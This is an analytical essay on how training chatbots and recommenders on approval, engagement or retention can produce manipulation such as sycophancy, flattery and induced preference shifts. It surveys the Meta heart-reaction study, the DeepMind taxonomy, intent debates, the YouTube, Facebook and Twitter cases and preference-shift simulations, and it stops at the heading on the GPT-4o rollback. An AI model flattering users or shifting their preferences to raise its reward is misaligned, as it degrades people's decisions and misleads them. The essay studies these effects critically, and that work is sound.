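# Engagement-Driven Training as a Source of AI Manipulation, and the Limits of Rules Against Techniques

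## Rules against manipulative techniques, and training for approval

AI manipulation is influence by an AI system that degrades people's decision-making by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information. Much of the public concern is about deliberate uses, such as a fraudster having a chatbot write scam messages, but manipulation can also arise without anyone intending it. Companies adjust chatbots, as they did video and news feeds, partly based on whether users approve of an answer, how much they use the product and whether they come back. This practice, called engagement optimization, can produce a system that flatters its users, agrees with them or encourages them to depend on it. The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, which the company withdrew within days because the model flattered users.

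Many of the safeguards that governments and companies have adopted are technique rules, meaning laws, policies or tests that forbid or limit named ways of influencing people, such as guilt appeals or false urgency. A design-goal rule instead forbids or limits what a product is built to achieve, such as users' emotional dependence, whatever technique it uses. It is unclear whether technique rules can cover behaviour that results from training.

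Suppose a man tells an assistant that he plans to quit his job and put his savings into a food stall. He has no permit for the site and has worked out the costs for only the first two months. The assistant replies that the plan is brave and well thought out, and that his enthusiasm will carry him through a hard start. It also offers to help him find a name. He taps the thumbs-up icon and comes back the next evening to discuss menus. The reply contains no threat, invented deadline or appeal to guilt, and since "well thought out" is an opinion, it may not even contain a false statement of fact. Which rule against manipulation, if any, does it break?

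### Reward signals and proxies

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to continue text. Its developers then train it to raise a score, called a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, people rate or compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers the reward model scores highly. Developers often combine several such scores and give each a weight.

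Developers want an assistant that benefits its users, but no instrument measures that directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the benefit. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to become a worse measure of its target once a system optimizes for it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that when the proxy is a person's feedback, a system can raise its score by influencing that person. They argue that a system trained through RLHF probably has an incentive to win its raters' approval by any means that work. They suggest that the authoritative tone of many chatbots may be an example, because it can lead raters to approve wrong answers.

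*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a chatbot on the reactions of its own users. Users of Meta AI can attach a heart, or "Love Reaction", to a reply, and about one message in a thousand receives one. The team collected a million examples from live traffic and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. The chatbot then generated four replies to each prompt and was trained towards the one the reward model scored highest, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The team also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each with its own prompts. They kept the weights of these two at 0.7 and 0.3 and gave the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which produced three versions of the chatbot.

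The team then ran an A/B test, a trial that gives different versions of a product to random groups of users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The middle version drew 9.7% more hearts than the one without the heart score, and the most heavily weighted version drew 28% more, a rise from about 0.10% to 0.13% of messages. The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the middle version and 16% in the most heavily weighted one. The most heavily weighted version also said goodbye more often, an unintended result of users' tendency to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. Replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish.

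The engineers specified a score, and the manner of the replies followed from what had earned that score before. That is the step that matters for the food stall, though none of this is evidence of manipulation or of harm to anyone. A closer parallel is that the heart model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people seldom reward an answer that turns them down. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples, saw little improvement, and relied on the safety score to counterbalance them.

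The Meta study also shows why it matters which user response a company trains on. An approval signal, such as a heart or a thumbs-up, is a user's immediate judgement of one output. Usage is the number of messages or minutes, which also rises when a confused user has to ask three times. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time; at Meta this meant people who were still active between eight and fourteen days after their first day. The three measures are related, but they can conflict. A share of hearts in first-day feedback that was ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, and the figure for thumbs-up was 5%, after controlling for how much people used the product that day. The team chose hearts partly for this reason. But the heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to close conversations, the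 opposite of what one would expect from training on usage.

Retention is the hardest of these to train on because it depends on much more than any single reply, though Han and colleagues name it among the targets they hope to optimize later. The time span also matters for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues observe that no system can make a person addicted in one step, but a capable system that optimizes over many steps could do so gradually. In the food-stall exchange, the thumbs-up is approval and the return the next evening is the beginning of retention. A reward signal built on either would favour the praise.

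### The list of mechanisms from Google DeepMind

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), written at Google DeepMind with co-authors from several universities, provides a list of manipulative techniques. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation. An output is manipulative under its definition if it meets three conditions: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what a person believes, prefers or does; it does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. The praise for the food stall plausibly meets all three, because it reinforces a decision, misrepresents how sound the plan is, and makes the man less likely to check his costs.

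The definition concerns how influence works, so the paper separates process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy or reasoning from the way they are influenced. Outcome harm, such as the loss of savings, comes from what the person then believes or does. On this account, manipulation always involves process harm, while either kind of persuasion can lead to outcome harm.

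El-Sayed and colleagues give five reasons for targeting manipulative processes rather than harmful outcomes. First, conversations with an AI system are reciprocal and can be long, so persuasion may be subtle. Second, people agree more widely that manipulative processes are wrong than they do about which outcomes are harmful. Advice to count calories, for example, can help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. Third, outcomes have many causes, which makes them harder to act on. Fourth, a manipulative process makes a bad outcome more likely, so work on the process reduces both kinds of harm. Fifth, companies had so far concentrated on outcomes. The argument from agreement is strong for techniques such as gaslighting, which hardly anyone defends. It is weaker for praise, because whether praising a user's plan is manipulative depends on whether the plan deserves it, and a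 judge has to assess the plan to find out.

The list covers six mechanisms, which are psychological routes by which a system influences people, and gives concrete features of a model that contribute to each one. The paper also ranks the mechanisms by their risk of process harm, to help developers decide which to tackle first.

| Mechanism | Some of the model features listed | Risk |
|---|---|---|
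| Deception and lack of transparency | misrepresenting its identity; false authority | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | social conformity pressure; fearmongering; gaslighting; threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | speaking as "I"; simulated emotion | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | politeness; mirroring; praise and flattery; sycophancy and agreeableness | Intermediate |
| Alteration of choice environment | anchoring; defaults; cherry-picking | Intermediate |
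| Personalisation | remembering details about the user; adapting to the user's views | Lower |

The taxonomy lists flattery and sycophancy under trust and rapport, at intermediate risk. Sycophancy here means agreeing with, praising or validating users regardless of accuracy or the users' interests. The claim that technique rules miss such behaviour because their drafters never thought of it is therefore wrong for this taxonomy and needs to be qualified.

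The list suggests two possible sources of trouble. First, flattery is in the same category as politeness, and the authors note that rapport supports honest argument as well as manipulation, so no sensible rule could forbid the whole mechanism. Second, the kind of behaviour that approval training favours falls under several entries. For example, an assistant that stops mentioning facts its user dislikes is adapting to the user's views, which the authors place under personalisation, the lowest-ranked mechanism. They warn that the features overlap and describe the ranking as inexact and open to challenge.

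The proposed mitigations target the mechanisms on the list. Developers can test how persuasive a model is, for example with a game in which one AI system must get its partner to say a secret word without arousing suspicion. They can also ask testers to provoke a particular mechanism, or prompt the model to avoid named strategies. They can train classifiers, programs that flag manipulative text, and use them to filter a chatbot's output or as a reward signal that penalises manipulation. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, might one day reveal manipulation that no reader of the output would notice. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had already built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. All three are in the higher-risk group, as one would expect if developers address the riskiest mechanisms first.

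Reinforcement learning from human feedback is among these mitigations, but El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that human raters may fail to notice many manipulative behaviours, which work below the level of awareness. Raters may even favour some of them, such as sycophancy, because of the mechanism at work. The same paper cites earlier research reporting that this kind of training can itself promote sycophancy. Raters asked to penalise threats will probably recognise them, but raters who have just enjoyed a compliment are poorly placed to detect flattery, and customers who tap the thumbs-up have not been asked to look for it. A classifier trained on expert judgements would avoid some of this, provided that someone builds one for flattery.

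### Whether manipulation requires intent

A more basic objection to calling the food-stall reply manipulative is that nobody meant to manipulate the man. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making and hold that someone must intend the influence to be hidden. They argue that people expect many causes of their choices to lie outside their awareness, so influences hidden by accident do not make them feel that their lives are no longer their own, while meddling by somebody else does.

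Susser and colleagues argue that an influence can be hidden even in plain view if it violates assumptions people normally rely on. Their example is graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. Most smokers understand what the pictures are for. But if the alcohol industry turned out to have bribed officials to print them, hoping to move smokers on to drink, the public would rightly feel manipulated, although the pictures had been visible all along. The food-stall reply can be read in the same way. The man sees the praise and assumes that it is a response to his plan. If it mainly reflects what earlier users rewarded, his assumption is false. By contrast, Susser and colleagues judged that Uber's messages urging drivers to stay on the road were not manipulative, because drivers could see how the messages were meant to influence them.

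The remaining requirement is intent, which the paper relaxes in practice. Because it is often impossible to establish how an influence affected a given person, the paper turns to "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company that trained on approval after researchers had published warnings about sycophancy might fail this foreseeability test without having intended to manipulate anyone.

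Carroll and colleagues instead study manipulation that designers did not intend. They describe incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four properties that a definition of manipulation might use. An incentive exists when a behaviour raises the reward that a system receives in training. One can check for it without knowing what anyone intended, by drawing a causal diagram and asking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through a person's beliefs, moods or preferences. In the food stall example, the path runs from the reply to the man's confidence, then to his thumbs-up, and then to the score. An incentive to manipulate does not show that a system will do so, because training may fail to find the behaviour that the incentive favours.

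For this reason Carroll and colleagues also consider intent, by which they mean only that the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This implies nothing about minds. Ashton's proposal, which they review, takes its criteria from criminal law. The system must have had alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will bring the result about, and benefit from it. Foresight is hard to establish in language models because any picture of the world they contain is implicit and hard to read out. Carroll and colleagues conclude that both including and excluding intent have drawbacks, since there is no agreed way to measure it, but a definition without it would count as manipulation even a single accidental output from a system trying out responses at random.

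There are also intermediate positions on intent. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Baron, who holds that a manipulator need only intend some aim and be reckless about the means. This fits a company that wants better ratings and does not ask how its model obtains them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intent can be imputed to an AI system from its designers, its product, its users or its foreseeable effects, the last of which resembles negligence. Legislators have taken different approaches to intent in financial markets, where manipulation must be intentional in the United States but need not be in the United Kingdom.

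Current definitions of manipulation differ on whether it must be intentional or covert. El-Sayed and colleagues quote an earlier definition by Susser and his co-authors that includes the word "intentionally", but the three conditions El-Sayed's group proposes do not mention intent. Two years later, a follow-up study from Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), described manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. A reward score might or might not count as such an objective. Manipulation may not even have to be covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) notes that guilt trips are a classic form of manipulation and are often entirely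 obvious to the person targeted.

The account based on incentives has a practical advantage for rules about training, because an inspector can read a chatbot's reward weights, as anyone can read Meta's, but cannot read a model's intentions or easily prove a company's. Its weakness is that almost any system that interacts with people has some incentive to influence them. A program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster would be useless without one. A rule based on incentives must therefore specify which influences are harmful, and Carroll and colleagues expect that question to be politically contentious in all but simple settings.

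### Four ways a rule can miss

A rule against manipulative techniques can list flattery and still fail to catch it. Such rules may fail in four ways to catch what an engagement-trained system does, and these failures need different fixes.

The behaviour may not be listed. El-Sayed and colleagues say that a complete list is infeasible and offer theirs as a starting point. Training will reinforce anything that raises the score, whether or not it has a name. The compulsive goodbyes of Meta's chatbot were harmless, but no one drafting a list of techniques would have thought to include them. Lawmakers and companies can add an entry only after somebody has noticed the behaviour.

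A listed behaviour may show only across many conversations. One warm reply to a man's plan for a food stall is unremarkable, but the same warmth for every plan over half a year is concerning if he has stopped asking his friends, even if a reviewer would flag none of the messages. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that long interactions allow persuasion in increments too small to notice. One of their examples of psychological harm is a mental health chatbot that inadvertently keeps people from seeking professional help by consistently validating their feeling that nobody understands them. A classifier that scores replies one at a time is unsuited to detecting these patterns. Someone would have to follow the same users over weeks or months.

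A behaviour can also be listed but not measured. The study by Akbulut and colleagues took its test items from the 2024 list. In nine experiments, 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model or read static information cards. A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparagement of an out-group, two ways of making people doubt their surroundings or perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. After consulting outside experts, the researchers chose these as the cues most vital for tracking threats to deliberative autonomy. Flattery and sycophancy are not among them, so the food-stall reply would have scored zero. At least one other benchmark, DarkBench, which the researchers mention,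 does cover sycophancy and tactics for retaining users.

Their results also weaken the case for counting techniques. The researchers had hoped that the frequency of cues might give early warning of actual influence, but it did not consistently predict whether participants changed their minds. On public policy, a model explicitly told to use the cues influenced people no more than a model given only a side to argue, although the instructions made a difference on some measures in finance and health. These findings are limited because the study counted every change of belief as success, including changes produced by good arguments. Still, a low count of forbidden techniques is weak evidence that a system has little influence.

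Finally, the rule may require a purpose that is absent. The European Union's ban, for example, covers "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and tests can also assume a purpose. In both versions of the Google DeepMind experiment, the researchers gave the model a covert goal in its instructions. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which introduced the findings for the company, presented them as research on AI being "misused". An assistant that flatters because flattery scored well in training has no such goal in its instructions, and nobody is misusing it. If the man with the food stall complained, the only purpose an investigator could readily document would be the company's wish for satisfied customers.

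## Recommender systems trained for clicks and watch time

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products each user of a platform sees. Companies optimized them for users' reactions long before they trained chatbots that way, so there is a longer record of the effects. In two well-documented cases, YouTube changed its objective from clicks to watch time in 2012, and Facebook changed its objective to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018. Each company was replacing a proxy that had worked badly and found that the new one had faults too.

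### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. A click is a poor sign that someone enjoyed a video, because people click before they have watched any of it. YouTube acknowledged this problem that year in the post *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, which mentioned thumbnails showing cleavage. A later post, *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), describes a tennis fan who wants Wimbledon highlights and clicks on one promising title after another, only to find people in their bedrooms talking about the match. The system counted each of those clicks in favour of a video that had disappointed the fan.

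In March 2012, YouTube's suggestions began to favour videos that increased the total time a viewer spent watching, including time spent on whatever they watched next. YouTube extended the change to search later that year. Some video makers shortened their videos so that more people would finish them, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes, but the company warned that neither tactic was likely to help.

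The number of views immediately fell by 20%, while the time people spent watching rose. YouTube took the rise as good news for viewers, writing in its 2012 post that if they watched more, "it signals to us that they're happier". The post also noted that households spent several hours a day watching television, that YouTube had a lot of growing to do, and that longer viewing could earn its partners more money. Using watch time dealt with misleading thumbnails and also suited the company's commercial interests.

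The 2021 post is more cautious about watch time. Its author recalls staying up late watching random videos when learning a language on the site would have been a better use of the evening. YouTube now asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. Most viewings aren't rated, so a machine-learning model predicts the missing ratings. The company also looks at whether people return. According to the trade publication PPC Land, YouTube director Beaupré said that no single metric is a good indicator of value and gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching a video for a payoff that never comes.

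Later research does not support the simple version of the best-known accusation against YouTube's recommendations, that they led viewers down "rabbit holes" to politically extreme videos. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which users often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions and links from other sites. YouTube reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, so optimizing for watch time may not always favour the most sensational material. But the company has an interest in that result, and outsiders cannot rerun the test.

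### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

For years, Facebook had favoured posts that its algorithms predicted people would like, comment on or otherwise engage with, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). In January 2018 Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the feed would prioritise posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming videos and articles was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Internal documents described in the *Wall Street Journal*'s *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that users might eventually leave.

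The new proxy was a points score for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned five, and a comment of about five or more different words earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's article for CNN Business, describes how the company arrived at these weights in little over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and ran experiments to see whether people who received more likes or comments then posted more. The score did not take account of what people said, so a long comment could earn 30 points whether it congratulated the author or insulted them.

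The change worked in business terms. The decline in comments slowed and, on most measures, more people used Facebook each day. Accounts differ on how much time they spent there. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz, citing an internal note, reports that people spent more time looking at their feeds.

Signs that the score rewarded conflict appeared within months. In the autumn of 2018 the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best. A list of things "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles about animals and self-care did poorly. That November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative,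 and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Political parties also noticed the effect, and one in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so it had its own reasons to complain, and the Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own conduct. The research memo and the user surveys that Facebook ran in the summer of 2018 are better evidence because they came from inside the company. In the surveys, many people felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook caused the divisions, but it doesn't address whether Facebook's score rewarded people for deepening them.

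Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to a component that promoted posts likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. In early tests on civic and health information, reducing the component's role limited the spread of false content, and the company did so in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo, would not go ahead if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Later that year the company planned to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. In August 2021 it announced wider tests of a feed that gave less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts.

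### Influence through selection and accumulation

Facebook's ranking mattered even if BuzzFeed's list broke no rule. It showed the list to far more people than it showed an article about animals, and it favored similar posts often enough for publishers to notice which posts reached more people.

The same can happen to a single viewer. Suppose the man with the food stall watches videos instead of using a chatbot. He watches one about a couple whose stall paid off their mortgage, and the recommender offers him another success story, then a third. All of them are true, and a reviewer who checked every video he watched would find nothing to remove. Owners whose stalls failed have posted videos too, but viewers like him tend to click away from those, so he never sees one. After a month he has a badly distorted idea of his chances.

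A ban on cherry-picking, which is on the list by El-Sayed and colleagues, might cover this case. It would need a standard for what counts as a fair selection, because any system that picks a few dozen videos out of billions leaves almost everything out. Such a standard is much harder to write than a ban on false deadlines.

YouTube demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its content rules without quite doing so, such as those claiming that the moon landing was faked. Human evaluators rate examples, a model extends their judgements to the whole site, and the recommender demotes whatever the model flags. YouTube reports that after it began doing this in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time on borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Demotion reaches material that a ban would miss, but it still depends on judging videos one by one, and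 would not demote the food-stall videos.

Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* makes a similar point with a much graver case. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died from an act of self-harm in 2017 after viewing a large amount of content about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. In 2022, a coroner ruled that this content had contributed to her death and found that the platforms' algorithms had shown her harmful material she had not requested. Some of it may have been objectionable on its own, but the quantity also mattered. Legal action over addictive feeds has since addressed the design of these systems.

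### When impulsive choices differ from considered ones

YouTube's 2012 argument assumed that people watch what they want to watch. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when this assumption fails, even if the platform sincerely wants to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. Refilling the bowl would have been sensible if it had held salad.

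Their model divides each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. The user sees one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and the user moves on to the next without making a decision. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. Each item gives system 2 an average value of v until it loses interest, and no value after that. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. The user also gives up W for every item, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

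A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an unwanted part, in which system 1 keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items. Adding them up gives:

- expected length of a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising either p or q makes sessions longer. But as long as v exceeds W, raising q increases the benefit, whereas raising p reduces it.

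Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5, q is 0.8 and p is 0. An average session then lasts five items and gives the user a benefit of 2.5. The platform changes its selection and records that the average session has lengthened to six items. Either of two changes could produce that average. If the new items hold the user's considered interest for longer, q rises to about 0.83 and the benefit rises to 3. If they are only harder to stop watching, p rises to 0.5 and the benefit falls to 1.5.

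If the platform keeps raising p, the average session reaches 7.5 items when p is about 0.71, and by then the benefit has fallen to zero. Beyond that point, system 2 foresees that a visit is not worth making, and the user stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when a platform changes only p, the selection that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. In the platform's data, engagement climbs steadily until the user quits "cold turkey". More compelling content may also be more valuable, in which case benefit and engagement can rise together for a while before benefit starts to fall. The platform cannot tell from session length when that happens.

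This model is theoretical, and its premise that the reflective self is the one that counts is assumed without argument. Still, it shows that optimizing for engagement can harm users even when the company is not greedy. It also suggests that YouTube's star ratings were a sensible addition, since they provide information that viewing time cannot. Return visits also look like a better proxy for user benefit than session length, because in the model system 2 decides whether to visit. But a return shows only that the user expects some benefit, not how much. The model also leaves out how past use of an addictive product changes how much a person will want or need it later. If a product creates dependence, retention may rise for that reason alone.

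### Systems that gain by changing their users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers what happens when a system can change users' preferences. Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, but also by making its users easier to predict, for instance by narrowing their interests or driving away people with unusual ones. This is an auto-induced distributional shift, a change that an algorithm causes in the population that supplies its data.

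Whether a system exploits this possibility depends on how its developers train it. A myopic recommender, which optimizes only for the next click, learns nothing from benefits that arrive later, so the incentive remains "hidden" from it. Krueger and colleagues tested whether changing the training method, but not the score, could reveal the incentive. They used population-based training, which runs many copies of a system at once, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best, and randomly changes their settings.

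One of their tests was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own past self. Defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round, while cooperating raises the reward in the next. Programs trained only on the current reward should defect, and with ordinary training they almost always did. With population-based training and many copies, they often cooperated. One likely reason is that copies that happened to cooperate did better over several rounds and so survived.

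The researchers then built a toy news site in which seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more loyal. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so tests on weak systems could miss it. Since the researchers had built some drift into the site, the experiment shows only that a training method can increase it. Still, a company does something similar when it tries several versions of a ranking and keeps the one with the best figures. Its engineers may have designed each version to optimize the next click, but choosing between versions this way can favour effects that take weeks to appear.

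In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated recommenders that plan ahead. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, with engagement highest for items that pointed the same way. Simulated users mostly chose items they would engage with, and their preferences gradually shifted towards those they expected the recommender to satisfy. All users' preferences started at around 130 degrees. The researchers made users behave more predictably near two other points on the circle, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users' preferences there.

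They then compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the long term. They also trained a penalized version of each on three equally weighted scores. The first was ordinary engagement, which depends on the user's preferences at the time. The second measured how well the same items would have suited the user's original preferences. The third measured how well they would have suited the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, which served as a rough stand-in for natural change.

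| Recommender | Engagement under current preferences | Under original preferences | Under "natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender obtained the most engagement by driving users towards a single region of the circle. An ordinary engagement metric would have ranked it first, even though the items it showed had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly, so short-sighted training does not fully protect against this. The penalty largely prevented the shift in the long-term system. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, although engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49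 to 5.28.

A real platform cannot observe its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from records of what users had seen and chosen. They used it to predict how preferences would shift under an undeployed recommender. Its estimates for the unpenalized long-term system were too favorable but still ranked that system below the penalized one. A company could in principle run the same check before launching a recommender.

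These results come from a setting designed to reward manipulation, with users who follow a rule from economic theory. Natural change is also hard to define, and the penalty would count against a recommender that introduced someone to a kind of music they came to love. The penalty is closer to a design-goal rule than to a rule against techniques, because it depends on how much users have changed, whatever technique caused the change.

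### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues tested whether a real ranking departs from what its users want, which neither of these models establishes. They audited Twitter, now X, in February 2023 and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In the company's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

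The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological set reflected people's own choices of whom to follow, so if angry tweets had been common only because users followed angry accounts, they would have been just as common in both sets.

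Tweets from the engagement ranking expressed more anger than chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after the engagement-ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. They reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions measured. The researchers had expected the ranking to leave people happier and less angry, since companies test rankings for their effect on retention.

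The comparison with what users said they wanted is the most important result for engagement optimization. Participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. So the ranking kept people on the site longer while showing them political tweets that they said they wanted less than those in a chronological feed. This is the gap between behaviour and considered preference that Kleinberg and colleagues modelled, though the audit cannot show that impulse caused it.

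As a possible remedy, Milli and colleagues also took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person said they wanted most. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it left out tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed more comfortable without making it fairer. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided.

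The study covered only a short period, its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and people do not normally stop to rate every tweet. A pool of twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, is also a poor test of what a feed built on stated preferences could offer.

### Whether feeds change attitudes

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election did not find that rankings hardened people's attitudes over time, as might be expected if rankings make people angrier for a moment. Guess and colleagues altered users' feeds and measured their hostility towards political opponents between two weeks and three months later. Milli and colleagues report that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on this hostility. In a related experiment, reshared posts amplified political news but did not detectably affect beliefs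 or opinions.

These findings are strong evidence against the idea that a feed can easily reshape its users' politics. They do not contradict the Twitter audit, in which people reported how they felt right after reading a particular tweet, because those feelings may fade. The experiments also could not detect an important indirect influence, the effect of ranking on what publishers and politicians post, because changing only some users' feeds does not change the incentives for posting. If a Polish party has already made most of its posts negative because negative posts spread further, people with a chronological feed will see those posts too. The audit may understate the effect of ranking for the same reason, since its chronological baseline included tweets by people who had learned what the algorithm promotes.

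The lack of a lasting change in attitudes also addresses only part of the concern about manipulation, because influence can affect what people do as well as what they believe. Twitter's ranking did change how long people stayed on the site.

### From selecting content to composing it

Much of this applies to chatbots. Neither the number of messages nor the length of a session shows whether a user is getting something valuable or finding it hard to stop. Chatbots can also have the incentive to change users, which Krueger and colleagues note can arise in any training on human feedback.

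The main difference is that a recommender can only select from what other people have made, while a chatbot composes its replies. Facebook's score affected content only through publishers and political parties, who took months to learn what it rewarded, and some of them complained about it. Training a chatbot on approval changes the content directly, without a publisher who could object. Kleinberg and colleagues compare platforms with vast amounts of content to a host who can engineer potato chips precisely to maximize how many a guest eats. The comparison fits a chatbot even better, because a chatbot can write a reply for one user at one moment.

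Chatbots are also harder for outsiders to study. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) points out that researchers can examine a social media algorithm by collecting what it shows, at least for public profiles, whereas only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, adds that social media companies infer people's preferences from behaviour, while chatbot users state theirs directly, sometimes along with their deepest secrets. Chatbot auditors would also lack a baseline like the chronological feed, which Milli and colleagues used and any user could switch on. The nearest equivalent is a version of the same model trained without the approval score, which usually only the company has.

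Asking users what they want is also a less promising remedy for chatbots. Twitter users could tell the researchers that they did not like the political tweets they were getting. But the man with the food stall does not know that his plan is unsound, so he would probably say that he valued the assistant's encouragement and wanted more of it.

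## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew an update to it that month. The company published two explanations of the update, and reporters later interviewed its staff, so outsiders know more about this case than about most changes to chatbots.

### Rollout and rollback

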